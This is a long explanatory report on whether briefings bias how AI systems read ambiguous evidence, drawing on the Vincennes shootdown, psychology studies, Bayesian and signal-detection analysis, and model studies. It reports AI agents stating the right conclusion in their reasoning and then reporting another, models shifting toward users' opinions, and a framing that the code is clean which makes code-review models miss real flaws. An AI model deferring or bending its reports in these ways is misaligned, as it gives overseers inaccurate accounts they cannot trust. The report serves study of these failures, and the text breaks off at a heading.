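# Do AI systems misread ambiguous evidence to fit a briefing?

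## What a briefing is, and how people have misread evidence through one

A briefing is what someone tells a system about a case before, or along with, the evidence it has to judge. For example, an air-defence officer might tell an AI system that an unknown radar contact is hostile and then give it the contact's track. The aircraft took off from an airfield that fighters and airliners share. It is flying towards the officer's ship at medium altitude, and nobody on board answers the radio. An attacker could do all this, but so could an airliner whose pilots are listening to another frequency. If the system calls it an attack run, it may be relying on the track or on what the officer said.

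Course, height and radio silence are observations, meaning evidence about the case itself. An observation is ambiguous when it is about as likely under one hypothesis (an attacker) as under its rival (an airliner). The system's verdict is its final report, "hostile" or "civilian". A briefing can affect the verdict in two ways. The system may misread an observation, either by describing it wrongly, so that a climb becomes a dive, or by giving it too much or too little weight. Or the system may defer to the briefing, reading the climb correctly but still reporting "hostile" because the briefing suggested it. Briefings are often right, and how far a system should follow one depends on how reliable the briefing is and how much can be learned from the track alone.

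### How a briefing reaches a language model

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. Both use what they learned in training and their context, which is all the material they receive for the current answer: instructions, documents, pictures and the conversation so far. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that it can query a database or run a program, take in the result and choose a next step.

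The word "hostile" can enter the context in several ways. Whoever deploys the model may write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A user may put it in a note. Search software may retrieve an intelligence report that contains it. An earlier tool call, such as a lookup of the aircraft's radio identification code, may have returned it. Another agent may have sent it in a hand-off, the message that passes one agent's judgement to the next. Markers in the context usually indicate which part came from where, but the model computes its answer from all the parts together, so it never processes the radar track alone unless someone builds a separate step for that.

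### The USS *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

Sailors have faced almost exactly this case. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died, as Dotterway (1992) recounts in a thesis on the incident, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*.

The crew expected an attack. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gives three reasons: intelligence warnings about the 4 July weekend, the recent arrival of Iranian F-14 fighters at Bandar Abbas, and a gun battle with Iranian boats. The battle was still going on when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from the airfield it shared with the fighters. About three minutes into the flight,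 the ship's identification supervisor reported a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. By then a colleague had tagged the track "F-14" on the large display in front of the captain. That display could not show altitude in real time. The ship's recorded data held only a civilian code for the aircraft. The investigators thought the supervisor's equipment might still have been aimed at the airfield and have picked up a military aircraft there.

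So the most specific part of the briefing was probably a faulty instrument reading that had turned into a label. People still study the case because several operators reported or later remembered the airliner descending, when it had climbed steadily.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's data | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, then a descent |
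| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 nautical miles | 12,370 feet | hearing of a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet (one operator); 10,000 feet and falling (another) |

The loudest reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out the contact's range and altitude over the ship's internal circuit. His own console would have shown the climb. The captain's adviser on air defence could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but relied on the shouted reports instead. The first public account by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also described a descent, with the airliner diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The *Los Angeles Times* later compared his account with Fogarty's in *Initial Information on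 Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Based on their advice, he gave the opinion that the coordinator had distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". This was called "scenario fulfillment", and in this report's terms it is a misreading.

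It is also contested. The investigators allowed that the coordinator might have called out only ranges, which fall as an aircraft approaches, and that his listeners might have mistaken them for altitudes. They traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the wreckage, which passed through that height 33 seconds after the missile struck. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, instead blamed a change in the airliner's track number during the flight, from 4474 to 4131. The old number now belonged to another aircraft 110 nautical miles away. The ship's records show that someone called up 4474 for five seconds at about the time the reports of a descent began. The aircraft with that number was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that one operator remembered for the airliner, whose real speed was about 380. Dotterway compared the recollections statistically with the recorded data and sided with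 Rogers. If they are right, some of the crew correctly read the numbers for the wrong aircraft.

The evidence cannot settle this, because nobody recorded what the crew said to each other on the internal circuit, and much of the testimony was recalled after the crew had learned what they had shot down. The frigate *Sides*, 18 nautical miles away, is a partial comparison. Its officers had heard the *Vincennes* report an F-14, yet they read the aircraft as climbing through 11,000 feet, and some of its crew took it for an airliner. Hearing the label did not make them misread the evidence, although the *Sides*, unlike the *Vincennes*, was not in a gun battle.

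Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had decided anything, since the captain would have treated an unidentified contact in the same way as an F-14. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The US Department of Defense file includes both opinions and Rogers' own list of reasons. Several of his reasons concern the briefing and have nothing to do with how the aircraft flew: the F-14s at Bandar Abbas, the holiday warnings, and the Iranian fighters that had flown during a clash in April. He also listed the fact that the ship had detected no radar emissions from the contact. This at first made him hold his fire, but he reasoned, correctly, that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. He therefore considered the lack of emissions consistent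 with an attack, and it no longer counted as evidence against the F-14 label.

### A film and a fingerprint

An experimenter can give people different briefings before showing them the same evidence, whereas nobody can rerun a disaster without the word "F-14". Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, recruited 70 Princeton undergraduates to assess Hannah, a nine-year-old fourth-grader. Some saw a film of her in a run-down city district and a fact sheet saying her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Others saw her in a leafy suburb, with a lawyer and a writer for parents. Half of each group rated her ability immediately. The other half first watched a second film, the same for everybody, in which she answered 25 test questions, getting some easy and some hard ones right and others of both kinds wrong. To check that the test film was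 ambiguous, ten other students watched only that film, and on average they placed her near her actual grade.

The background had little effect by itself. Students who had seen only the first film rated Hannah close to her grade whichever neighbourhood it showed, with a reliable difference in just one of three subject areas. The test film was the same for both groups, but it widened the gap between them. Students who had also seen it differed in all three areas, with one group placing her above her grade and the other below.

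They also disagreed about what had happened on the film. Students who had seen the suburb estimated that Hannah answered 94 percent of the easy questions correctly, against 79 percent among those who had seen the city. The estimates were 69 and 53 percent for the moderately difficult questions, and 37 and 36 percent for the hard ones. The suburb group also thought the test was harder, which made her mistakes easier to excuse. A link between family income and school results might justify different guesses about a child's ability, but it is a much weaker reason for different estimates of how many questions she got right on the same film.

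The students gave those counts from memory, so the bias may have entered when they recalled the film rather than while they watched it. The percentages are rough because each of the four main groups had 15 students. Darley and Gross also considered that students who saw only the background might have formed opinions and kept them quiet. The researchers had promised anonymity to discourage this but could not rule it out.

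It is hard to find out what experts saw before they were briefed, but there is a record of this for one famous error. After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag. On 19 March the FBI's laboratory attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and agents arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and Mayfield was freed the next day. This chronology comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

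The briefing in this case was a search result. Before searching the FBI's database, the first examiner had marked seven details in the blurred print, places where a ridge of skin ends or splits. The software then returned the most similar prints on file, including Mayfield's. After comparing the blurred print with Mayfield's, the examiner changed his reading of five of the seven details, each time making it a closer match to Mayfield's. Daoud's prints later made it possible to check both readings. In the review's chapter on causes, *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the investigators found that the examiner had been right the first time on four of those five details. His original marks served as a baseline run, a judgement of the same print without the briefing, and showed that the briefing had made a trained examiner less accurate.

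A real resemblance between the prints also contributed to the error. Ten details of the print resembled both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's, a coincidence so rare that it also misled the court-appointed expert. The examiner then charted five more details that matched nothing on Daoud's finger, bringing the count to fifteen. The laboratory required a supervisor's written approval only when there were fewer than twelve, though the Office of the Inspector General did not conclude that this review would have caught the error. The laboratory did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when it made the identification. But the Inspector General's investigators thought that his religion and his legal work for a convicted terrorist probably contributed later to the examiners' failure to reconsider properly after the Spanish police had raised doubts. The Office recommended several remedies, including a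 rule that examiners write down what they see in a print before they compare it with anyone's.

### Where language models do this kind of work

By late 2026, a language model in such a pipeline rarely receives evidence alone. When it reviews a change to a program, it often also gets the programmer's description of the change. A vision-language model drafting a report on an X-ray may get the referring doctor's note, and a model sorting job applications may get a recruiter's comments.

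Military use is harder to see from outside. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the decision-support systems that companies were offering to armed forces, and named Palantir and Scale AI among the firms that advertised products built on language models. In some early demonstrations, a single assistant identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed courses of action and sent commands to an uncrewed vehicle. Advertisements are weak evidence of what a navy uses, but an assistant that both reads the intelligence and identifies the units would have the briefing and the observations in the same context.

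The usual safeguard is a person who approves the decision. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that such approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In the *Vincennes* case, the commander of the joint task force approved the engagement on the condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He relied on a report that an F-14 was inbound, and he had no live data from the ship and no time to check.

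## When following a briefing is reasonable and when it is an error

Suppose the officer gives the system a probability instead of saying "hostile". Based on the intelligence and the airfield, he puts the chance that the contact is an attacker at 60 percent and the chance that it is an airliner at 40 percent. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given evidence, determines how far the track should move that estimate.

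The rule is simplest in odds. Sixty percent against 40 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of an attacker. These are the prior odds: how much more probable one hypothesis is than its rival before anyone considers the observation. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Multiplying the two gives the odds after the observation:

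P(attacker | track) ÷ P(airliner | track) = (P(attacker) ÷ P(airliner)) × (P(track | attacker) ÷ P(track | airliner))

The vertical bar means "given". Dividing the odds by the odds plus one gives the probability, so odds of 1.5 become 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60 percent.

If an attacker and an airliner are equally likely to fly this track, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a system that follows the briefing's 60 percent is correct. If the system instead treats an attacker as three times as likely as an airliner to fly it, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent, and nothing in the track justifies the extra 22 points.

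Now suppose the aircraft climbs steadily along a civil air route, which is four times as likely from an airliner. The odds should fall to 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375, a probability of 27 percent. A system that treats the climb as only twice as likely from an airliner lowers the probability too little, to 43 percent.

In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled an agent that misinterprets new information as support for what it already believes. The agent gives its favoured hypothesis a higher probability than a correct calculation would, and that hypothesis may even be more likely wrong than right. For example, if a system puts the probability that a contact is hostile at 60 percent, an observation twice as likely from an airliner as from an attacker should lower it to 43 percent. A system that misreads the observation as balanced still reports 60 percent, even though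 the contact is now more likely to be an airliner. Rabin and Schrag also showed that the agent can become nearly certain of something false. Three balanced observations, each misread as favouring an attacker 3 to 1, would raise the probability from 60 to 98 percent.

One way to make that mistake is to consider only one hypothesis. Suppose nine in ten attackers would fly straight at the ship, but so would nine in ten airliners on this route. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the flight path is not evidence of an attack. Someone who considers only attackers would miss this. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the psychological research, reports that people often check how well an observation fits the hypothesis they have in mind without checking how well it fits the alternative, even when they have nothing to gain from the answer. Since the error needs no motive, there is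 no reason to assume that a program is immune to it.

### Four routes to the same verdict

After a briefing, a system can come to report a track as hostile in at least four ways. It may update legitimately, giving the briefing and the track the weight each deserves. It may misread the track because of the briefing, or read it correctly and defer to the briefing anyway. AI agents have deferred in this way, stating the right conclusion in their reasoning and then reporting another. Or the system may be obeying an instruction, such as an order to report every unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas as hostile until it answers the radio.

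An order to report "hostile" on little evidence can be sensible. A missed attacker may sink the ship, while a false alarm may require only a second look, so a commander may want a low decision threshold. The danger is that someone may later treat the report as a finding that the track is hostile.

The table applies all four to the contact, on the assumption that a system left to its own judgement reports the more probable hypothesis. Each cell gives the probability the system assigns to an attack, then its verdict.

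| What the system does | Balanced track | Climbing track, 1 to 4 against an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Updates legitimately | 60%, "hostile" | 27%, "civilian" |
| Misreads | 82%, "hostile" | 43%, "civilian" |
| Defers | 60%, "hostile" | 27%, "hostile" |
| Obeys an instruction | 60%, "hostile" | 27%, "hostile" |

On the balanced track, all four verdicts are the same. On the climbing track, the system that misreads gives the same verdict as the one that updates properly, so a test that records only verdicts would miss the misreading. Asking for the probability would expose it, but would not separate deference from obedience, because those differ in what someone told the system to do. Even that can be unclear, since "Treat this contact as hostile" in a system prompt could be an order about the verdict or a clumsy way of passing on intelligence.

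Writers on AI often use "confirmation bias" for several of these at once. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) applies the term to a chatbot that accepts the premise of a loaded question and to one that leaves out counterarguments because its training data lean one way. Neither case has to involve misreading an observation, since the user may not have supplied one. Nickerson uses the term for unwittingly acquiring and using evidence selectively, which would cover the misread radar track but not a model that reads the track correctly and then agrees with the officer anyway.

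### Counting the briefing twice

Ten minutes after the officer's briefing, a written intelligence summary arrives, and its writer also calls the contact hostile. Suppose an attacker and an airliner were equally probable before the briefing, and the officer's word alone raised the odds of an attacker to 1.5 to 1. If the summary's writer had a separate source as good as the officer's, the odds should rise further to 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 percent.

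If the author copied the officer's assessment, however, the summary would read the same whether the aircraft was an attacker or an airliner. For a system that already has the briefing, the summary's likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer remains 60 percent. A system that counts the copy as new evidence reaches 69 percent, and a second copy takes it to 77 percent. This mistake is easy to make because the system may be giving each report the weight that an independent report would deserve. To avoid it, the system needs to know where each report came from.

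Such a loop could have formed in the *Vincennes* incident. Officers on the frigate *Sides* heard the cruiser's crew report an F-14. If the officers had repeated that label over the radio, the *Vincennes* crew could have mistaken their own identification for independent confirmation.

A single reader can also count a briefing twice without any second report. If a smeared radar return fits a climb and a descent equally well, a system with good reason to expect an attacker may reasonably guess that the aircraft is descending. But that guess came from the briefing, so the system should not use it to raise the probability of an attack above 60 percent.

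### Does a changed verdict prove bias?

The obvious experiment is to compare the briefed system with a baseline run without the briefing. If the verdict changes, it is tempting to conclude that the briefing has biased the system. The argument runs as follows:

1. The system receives the same observations in both runs.
2. It gives a different verdict when it also receives the briefing.
3. Only the briefing differs between the runs, so the briefing caused the change.
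4. A verdict about a case should depend only on the observations of that case.
5. The changed verdict is therefore an error.

An experimenter can make sure that the observations are the same. Showing that the briefing caused a difference in the answers requires enough repetitions of each run, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. The main problem is the claim that only the observations should count.

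A briefing is itself evidence if the person giving it knows something. Suppose this officer calls 60 percent of attackers and 40 percent of airliners hostile. His word then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and should raise the probability of an attacker from 50 to 60 percent. A system that had been undecided would be right to change its verdict, and wrong to ignore him. If he calls every contact hostile, the ratio is 1 and his word should change nothing. The two runs look the same with either officer, so the experimenter also needs to know how often such briefings have been right.

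Trust in a good source can justify following a briefing even when the evidence points the other way. If the officer's record supports 95 percent confidence that the aircraft is hostile, the prior odds are 19 to 1. The climbing track favours an airliner by four to one, which lowers the odds to 4.75 to 1, or 83 percent, so "hostile" is still the better verdict. Someone who saw only the track and the verdict would probably suspect the system of deferring to the briefing. The verdict is reasonable, but a system that stays at 95 percent is wrong because it has given the track no weight.

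In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Kelly examines an argument for keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. If a reader accepts a briefing that a contact is hostile, any evidence that it is an airliner must be misleading, and a sensible reader ignores misleading evidence. Kelly calls this Kripkean dogmatism, after the philosopher Saul Kripke, who devised the puzzle. Kelly's answer, taken from Gilbert Harman, is that contrary evidence may remove the justification for the original belief, and the reader then no longer has a reason to call that evidence misleading.

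Kelly also argues that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. For the contact, the order doesn't matter because 1.5 × 1/4 equals 1/4 × 1.5. If a system reports 43 percent when it gets the briefing first and 27 percent when it sees the climbing track first, at least one of those figures is wrong, and an experimenter can tell this without knowing the correct one.

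People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, and Kelly does not think that this alone makes their conclusions unreasonable. A system briefed to expect an attack might check a reported climb closely and find that the altitude belongs to another aircraft with a reused track number. That is a real flaw in the evidence, whatever prompted the search. But if the system reasoned that the climb must be an instrument error because the contact is hostile, it would not have identified a flaw in the evidence.

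How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis also depends on which alternatives the reader has thought of. Radio silence makes the contact look more suspicious until someone suggests that the pilots are on another frequency. Two readers with the same data may therefore reasonably disagree if one has thought of more explanations. But a reader who checks only the observations that contradict their belief will miss errors in those that support it. Kelly concludes that people who know they have this habit should be less confident in the beliefs it has favoured. People who don't know may be reasonable in believing what their skewed evidence supports. An engineer who has measured the habit in a model knows about it, and so should be less confident in the conclusions it has led the model to favour.

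The strongest objection to the argument from changed verdicts is that a briefing can properly change what an observation means. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both correctly see that white is winning, but one concludes that Smith is the stronger player and the other that Jones is, because they disagree about who is playing white.

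Jern and colleagues used Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show which facts influence which others, to find out when the same observation can properly move two readers' beliefs in opposite directions. If background facts affect the observation only through the hypothesis, readers who agree on how the facts are connected must agree on which hypothesis the observation favours. If some background fact affects the observation by a separate path, readers who hold different beliefs about that fact can properly move in opposite directions. In simulations of this second kind of network with randomly chosen probabilities, two readers moved further apart in about 5 to 12 percent of trials.

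Suppose attackers normally fly with their radar off a quarter of the time, while an airliner never emits a fighter's radar signal. Radar silence from a contact is then four times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker, and it lowers the probability of an attack from 60 to 27 percent. If the officer adds that attackers have lately kept their radar off nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio becomes 0.9 and the probability falls only to 57 percent. The briefing rightly removes most of the silence's weight as evidence against an attack. Captain Rogers reasoned this way about the missing radar emissions. How much the silence should still have counted against an attack depended on how often F-14s actually flew with their radar off.

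The word "hostile" by itself gives no information about tactics. A system that discounts radar silence only because of that word is misreading the evidence, unless the word also indicates which kind of attacker to expect. Reading a recorded climb as a descent is an error regardless of what the system knows about tactics.

Jern and colleagues also show that a large change in belief can be legitimate. In one of their examples, two doctors disagree about which of two classes of disease a patient has. Each class contains two diseases. A test names the right disease 70 percent of the time and each of the three wrong ones 10 percent of the time. Doctor A thinks the first class is 65 percent probable, mostly because of one common disease in it. Doctor B thinks the same of the second class. Two tests then come back, one naming the disease A thinks most likely and the other naming the disease B thinks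 most likely. The tests cannot both be right, and each doctor has good reason to reject the one naming the disease they consider rarer. Bayes' rule therefore requires each doctor to go from 65 to 82 percent confidence in their own class, so they end up disagreeing more than before. The 82 percent in the case of the contact, by contrast, came from a misreading.

People follow this logic only in part. Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a chart of how common each disease was, followed by two conflicting test results. Some participants also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43 percent became more certain when they should have, compared with 22 percent in a control group whose certainty should not have changed. Among participants who did not have to choose, the most common reaction was to become less certain, even when they should have become more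 certain.

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. Lord and his co-authors accepted that people may reasonably give more credit to studies that agree with a well-founded belief, but objected to using those ratings to strengthen the same belief. Kelly rejects even giving such studies more credit, because it makes the conclusion depend on which study someone happened to read first. Jern and colleagues defend both steps in some cases. Their disagreement with Kelly is smaller than it looks, because their calculation discounts whichever result is less plausible given everything else, and so gives the same answer whatever order the studies are read in. They do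 not claim that the participants in 1979 actually reasoned like this, only that the published data cannot rule it out.

Background knowledge cannot justify becoming more confident whatever the evidence shows. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of assumptions makes this rational, because the probability before an observation must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the contact is as likely as not to emit radar signals, and emissions would raise the probability of an attack from 60 percent to 82, then silence must lower it to 38. A system that treats both emissions and silence as signs of an attack is making an error, whatever the officer knows about enemy tactics.

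### Checking a model against its own probabilities

Outside an invented example, the correct likelihood ratio for a track may be unknown, let alone the ratio for a moral question. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *BASIL* by asking the model for its own figures and checking whether they are consistent with one another. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but the method would also work for a briefing.

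For each case they ask the model how probable an outcome is, how probable a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true, and how probable it would be if the outcome were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to state after seeing the evidence:

implied probability = P(E | X) × P(X) ÷ (P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × (1 − P(X)))

If a model estimates a 60 percent chance that a contact is hostile before considering its track, and estimates that 30 percent of attackers and 30 percent of airliners would fly that track, its estimate should stay at 60 percent because the track is equally likely either way. If it then reports 82 percent, its answer is 22 points higher than its own figures imply.

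Atwell and colleagues asked models for the final probability with a prompt that contained no opinion, the opinion of a third party with a common first name, or the same opinion with "I" in place of the name. The tasks were to predict how a conversation would end, judge whether an action was moral, and judge whether it was acceptable in a particular country. A GPT-5-series model wrote the additional evidence for the first two tasks. Two annotators reviewed a sample of it and rated 77 percent of the conversation evidence and 92 percent of the moral evidence as high quality.

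The shifts in the table are changes in the logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 0.69 doubles the odds. The last column gives the typical gap (root mean square) between the stated and implied probabilities when the prompt contained no opinion.

| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it | Gap with no opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
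| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | −0.04 | 1.16 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | −0.08 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 45 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 27 |

All six models moved further towards an opinion when it was the user's than when it was someone else's. The total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion ranged from 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama. For a contact at 60 percent, those shifts would give 64 and 83 percent. GPT-4o mini moved mainly because somebody held the opinion, and whose opinion it was made little difference. The effect of somebody holding an opinion is more relevant to a briefing, since an intelligence officer is usually a third party. Perhaps the most sobering result is in the last column, which shows that the models' probabilities were far from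 consistent even without any opinion.

These models are small and much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and the figures depend on how the researchers asked the questions. When they asked the same question five times and allowed the answers to vary, the smallest Llama's total shift fell from 1.16 to 0.51.

The user's opinion had a mixed effect on consistency. An opinion that pushed a model's estimate higher necessarily increased the error if the estimate was already too high by the model's own figures, and usually reduced it if the estimate was too low. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

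That description assumes that the opinion deserved no weight. The implied probability accounts for the evidence E but not for the fact that someone holds an opinion, although Atwell and colleagues say that a rational agent should treat an opinion as evidence. Suppose a model starts from an even chance, sees a balanced track and hears from the officer whose opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It should answer 60 percent, but BASIL would record an error of 10 points. The third-party condition helps because it shows how far the model moves for an unnamed stranger's opinion, but a user may know more or less than that stranger.

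Consistency is also a weaker standard than accuracy. A model that believes 60 percent of attackers but only 20 percent of airliners would fly the balanced track can raise its probability of an attacker from 60 to 82 percent without contradicting itself. Atwell and colleagues ask for these likelihoods with no opinion in the prompt, so an opinion cannot distort them. If an operator left the briefing in the prompt for every question, it could distort both the likelihoods and the final estimate, and the misreading would look consistent.

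Atwell and colleagues also tried to make the models more consistent. Correcting a model's starting probabilities against known outcomes reduced the error if its later probabilities were adjusted to match, but increased it if they were not. They then retrained one version of the smallest Llama to imitate its own most consistent answers, and another to prefer the more consistent of two answers. Both became more consistent. After the imitation training, the model shifted only 0.12 further towards a user's opinion than towards a third party's, down from 1.16. But its shift towards the third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

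## Change of threshold or loss of discrimination: security review of code

Asking a model for probabilities can reveal contradictions in its answers, but not whether they are correct. If the experimenter knows the correct answer for every case, counting the model's misses and false alarms tests its accuracy more directly. A system told to expect an attack will probably identify more attackers. If it also labels more airliners as attackers, it may have become more likely to label any aircraft "hostile", without getting better or worse at telling the two apart.

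Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, measures these two things separately. It assumes that the system gives each track a score for how suspicious it looks. The scores of airliners form one bell curve, and the scores of attackers form another of the same width, further up the scale. The system reports "hostile" whenever a score passes its decision threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of attackers it reports as hostile, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of airliners it reports as hostile. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The threshold, c, is measured from the point halfway between them:

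d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A system with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance at telling hostile from not hostile. A system with a negative c answers "hostile" readily, and one with a positive c does so only on strong evidence. The table applies the formulas to the radar contact.

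| What happens to the system | Attackers reported hostile | Airliners reported hostile | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing, even odds | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Threshold falls slightly | 89% | 21% | 2 | −0.2 |
| Threshold falls a lot | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Discrimination halves | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |

Moving the threshold is often the right response to a briefing. If a missed attacker and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

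best c = ln(P(airliner) ÷ P(attacker)) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. At even odds the best threshold is 0. When the officer puts the chance of an attack at 60 percent, it falls to −0.41 ÷ 2, or about −0.2, as in the second row. Dividing by d′ means that the less a system can learn from the track, the further it should move towards the briefing. A system that learns nothing from tracks should just repeat what the officer told it.

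An experimenter can't tell from the two numbers why a verdict changed. A system that misreads every track as slightly more threatening adds the same amount to every score, which has exactly the same effect as lowering the threshold. If the system instead deferred to the briefing in half of all cases, reporting "hostile" whatever the track looked like, it would call 92 percent of attackers and 58 percent of airliners hostile. Its measured d′ would fall to 1.2, even though it read tracks as well as before. To separate misreading from deference, the experimenter also has to look at how the system describes the evidence.

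Code suits this kind of experiment because a program either has a security flaw or doesn't, whatever anyone has told the reviewer. When developers fix a flaw, they leave two versions of the code that often differ by only a few lines, and a good reviewer should flag the old version and clear the new one. A briefing can reasonably change how likely a reviewer thinks a flaw is, but it seldom changes what a line of code does. Exceptions include a note that another part of the program has already checked the input.

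### Telling a model that the code is clean

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, gave six language models 247 files with a known flaw and 250 in which developers had fixed one, all from open-source projects. Some flaws let an attacker insert commands into a web page or a database query, and others let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Half the files were longer than 707 lines, and more than half the fixes changed five lines or fewer.

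Each model judged every file under five framings. One was a neutral request for a review, two suggested that the code had a flaw, and two suggested that it had none. The stronger of these last two told the model that someone had reviewed the code and found it free of the flaw in question, and asked the model to confirm this.

When the request was neutral, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, flagged 97.2 percent of the flawed files but correctly cleared only 3.2 percent of the patched ones. Under the strong reassurance, it cleared 98.0 percent of the patched files but flagged only 3.6 percent of the flawed ones.

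| Request to GPT-4o-mini | Flawed files flagged | Patched files flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.06 | −1.88 |
| Strong reassurance | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.25 | 1.93 |

The model's verdict depended almost entirely on the request. The threshold moved by 3.8 standard deviations, while discrimination stayed close to zero. The small rise in d′ comes from nine flagged files in one group and five in the other, a difference that could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the reassurance helped.

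The formula for the best threshold suggests that a fall of more than 93 points in detection could be a reasonable response to the note rather than severe bias. Even with a d′ of 0.25, a reviewer that knew how little it learned from the code would be right to move its threshold this far if the note multiplied the odds that a file was clean by only about 2.6. Mitropoulos and colleagues attached the note to flawed and patched files alike, so it was uninformative, but the model could not have known that. Its more basic failure was that it could not tell the files apart even under the neutral request, where a high detection rate concealed the problem. The model may also have treated the request to "confirm" as an instruction about the verdict, in which case some of the change came from following that instruction.

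When the prompt described the code as clean, detection rates for the four older models in the study fell by between 16 and 93 percentage points. Suggesting that the code had a flaw had a much smaller effect. With the neutral request, five of the six models already flagged at least 88 percent of the patched files, and Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4 percent, so most had little room for an increase. The smaller effect therefore doesn't show that the models resisted alarming briefings.

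Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, lost only 6.9 points of detection. If discrimination stays the same, a model that starts between 90 and 97 percent would lose that much with a threshold shift of 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 3.8 for GPT-4o-mini. It is hard to judge from the labels whether discrimination did stay the same, because a patched file is only known to be free of the flaw that its developers fixed. Mitropoulos and colleagues checked 240 alarms on patched files by hand, 40 from each model, and found that a quarter of them, and 57.5 percent of those from Opus, pointed to other real flaws, which developers later fixed.

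Real flaws in the patched files can make a capable reviewer look careless. If Opus flagged 88 percent of these files and 57.5 percent of those alarms were real, then about half of the supposedly clean files had flaws, and its false-alarm rate on the rest was 76 percent. The hit rate, in turn, can be too high, because a model may flag a flawed file for the wrong reason. With the neutral request, 54.0 percent of Opus's explanations for its detections identified the right flaw. Under the strong reassurance this rose to 61.5 percent, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 42.4 to 58.5 percent. A higher threshold would produce this pattern, because the weakest detections would disappear first.

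The 181 alarms that were actually false show that models misread code even without a briefing. In 40 percent of them the model had overlooked a safety check in the file, and in 39 percent it had made a false statement about what the code did. Opus, for instance, reported that a multiplication could overflow because the program converted to a larger number type only afterward, but the conversion came first. An experimenter who found such an error only in a briefed run might wrongly blame the briefing.

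### Prior verdicts, reputations and consequences

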